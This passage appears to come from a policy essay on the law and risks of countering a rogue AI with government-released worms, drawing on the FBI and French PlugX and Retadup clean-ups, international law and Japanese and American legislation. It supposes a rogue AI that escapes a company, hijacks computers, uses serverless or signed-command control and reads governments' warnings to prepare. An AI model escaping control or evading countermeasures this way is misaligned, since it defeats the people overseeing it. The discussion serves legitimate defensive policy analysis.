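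This pattern answers many of Bontchev's objections to good viruses, but it works only if the authorities can send commands that the hostile code will accept. PlugX accepted commands from whoever controlled the right address. Copies of a rogue AI might need no central server, or might accept only signed messages, as Kimwolf does. The authorities would then have no channel to take over. They might still find one if the AI relied on ordinary botnet software to manage its hijacked machines.

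The operations were also slow by the standards of Vermeer's scenario. France began removing PlugX ten months after Sekoia acquired the address, though nobody treated the worm as an emergency and officials could presumably move faster in a crisis. The American rule is also poorly suited to a worm. It authorises searching, seizing and copying data, and it covers computers that somebody has already damaged, whereas a patching worm would also enter undamaged ones. A judge would have to interpret the rule very broadly to approve a program that kept a computer busy with useless calculations indefinitely.

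### Notice, consent and machines abroad

The American owners did not agree to the removal of PlugX, and most did not know their computers were infected. The FBI asked the court for permission to delay telling them until 11 January 2025, because publicity might have prompted the hackers to change the malware before the work was finished. Someone whose computer the FBI cleaned in late August may therefore have waited more than four months to find out. Even then, the FBI sent the notice to internet providers and asked them to pass it on, alongside announcements on government websites. After an earlier FBI operation under a Texas warrant, the US Department of Justice asked a court to unseal some of the papers, partly so that it could notify more victims.

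Secrecy also harms the owner. PlugX let hackers copy files, and an owner who learns of the infection months later has lost time to find out what they took. Deleting the malware may also destroy evidence the owner would have wanted to keep. But contacting owners first would have left spies with a way in while officials tried to reach thousands of people, and the German experience suggests that many of them would have done nothing.

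Civil-liberties groups, including the Electronic Frontier Foundation, opposed the rule on remote searches before it took effect in 2016, because it lets a single judge approve the hacking of a very large number of computers whose owners are victims, not suspects. The FBI's tests offer some protection, but nobody can test a command on every combination of software that thousands of strangers use. The PlugX warrants were at least narrow, since they named one variant of one program and listed exactly what the FBI could delete.

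The agent told the court that the command would affect only computers in the United States. But according to a footnote in the affidavit, an internet address reveals a computer's location only "within limits". For example, a traveller abroad who connects through an American company's network may appear to be in the United States. This risk is small when the command only performs a harmless deletion, and the FBI's method was much more precise than any known worm's.

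The French server openly removed Retadup from infected computers wherever they were, and most were in countries where a French prosecutor has no authority. No government is known to have protested, possibly because the server's command only removed a criminal's program and each computer had contacted it first. The Budapest Convention does not clearly cover this kind of clean-up. It allows police to read data stored in another member country if the data are public or if somebody with authority over them consents, but it does not mention deleting programs there.

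### When a state releases code abroad

A worm that a government released against a rogue AI would be much harder for other countries to overlook. It would break into computers that had not contacted anybody, take up their processing power or disable them, and then use them to attack others. Restricting it to domestic addresses might not keep it inside the country because, as Weaver and Ellis warn, laptops move between networks.

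Governments disagree about how far international law forbids a state from entering another country's computer systems without authorisation. France's defence ministry said in 2019 that any such entry into French systems could breach French sovereignty. Britain's Attorney General had argued in 2018 that no specific rule forbade it unless it amounted to prohibited intervention in another state's affairs. A worm that shut down hospitals or power companies would be hard to defend under either view.

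The government could plead necessity, as a private person might. Under the UN International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility, the act must be the only way to protect an essential interest from grave and imminent danger, and it must not seriously impair the essential interests of other states. A state also cannot plead necessity if it contributed to the emergency. If the rogue AI had escaped from an American company, other governments could argue that the United States had contributed by failing to control it. The United States would also struggle to justify the worm as a response to another state's wrongdoing, because most of the hijacked computers would be in countries that had done nothing wrong.

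The legal argument may matter less than what the other government believes at the time. If Chinese officials found American military code spreading through their power companies, they would have to decide quickly whether it was aimed at an AI or at them. Some of the American officials in Smith and colleagues' exercises wrongly suspected China, and Chinese officials could make a similar mistake about the United States. Washington could warn Beijing beforehand and explain how to recognise the worm, but a rogue AI reading either government's messages would also see the warning and could prepare. The FBI kept the PlugX removals secret for much the same reason.

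### Japan's law and the American bills

In May 2025 Japan's parliament passed legislation on "active cyber defence", which allows the police to enter and disable servers that attackers are using, including servers abroad. The armed forces can do so against the most serious attacks. An independent commission must normally approve each operation in advance. To detect attacks, the government can also collect data about internet traffic that crosses Japan's borders. It planned to have the whole system running by 2027.

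The law settles whether Japanese officials may act under Japanese law, but it cannot give them another country's consent. It is also designed for cases in which officials have identified a particular server and can explain to the commission why they want to disable it. A worm finds its hosts after its release, so the commission would have difficulty approving one in this way.

Some members of the US Congress have wanted to let private victims act against their attackers. Representative Tom Graves introduced the Active Cyber Defense Certainty Act in 2017 and again in 2019. It would have protected companies from prosecution if they entered an attacker's computer to identify or monitor the attacker or to disrupt the attack, provided they told the FBI first. Neither version became law.

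Even Graves's bill would have been of little use to the author of a vigilante worm. It excluded conduct that destroyed other people's data on somebody else's computer, and it did not allow companies to break into innocent third parties' computers that an attacker was using. Those are the computers a rogue AI would have hijacked. The bill also left companies open to civil lawsuits.

In August 2025, Representative David Schweikert introduced a more aggressive proposal, the Scam Farms Marque and Reprisal Authorization Act. It would let the President commission private parties to act against foreign cybercriminals, much as governments once licensed privateers to capture enemy ships. The bill went to the House Committee on Foreign Affairs and will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first. It targets criminals and their property abroad, so it would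 not authorize a company to release a worm against an AI on American computers.
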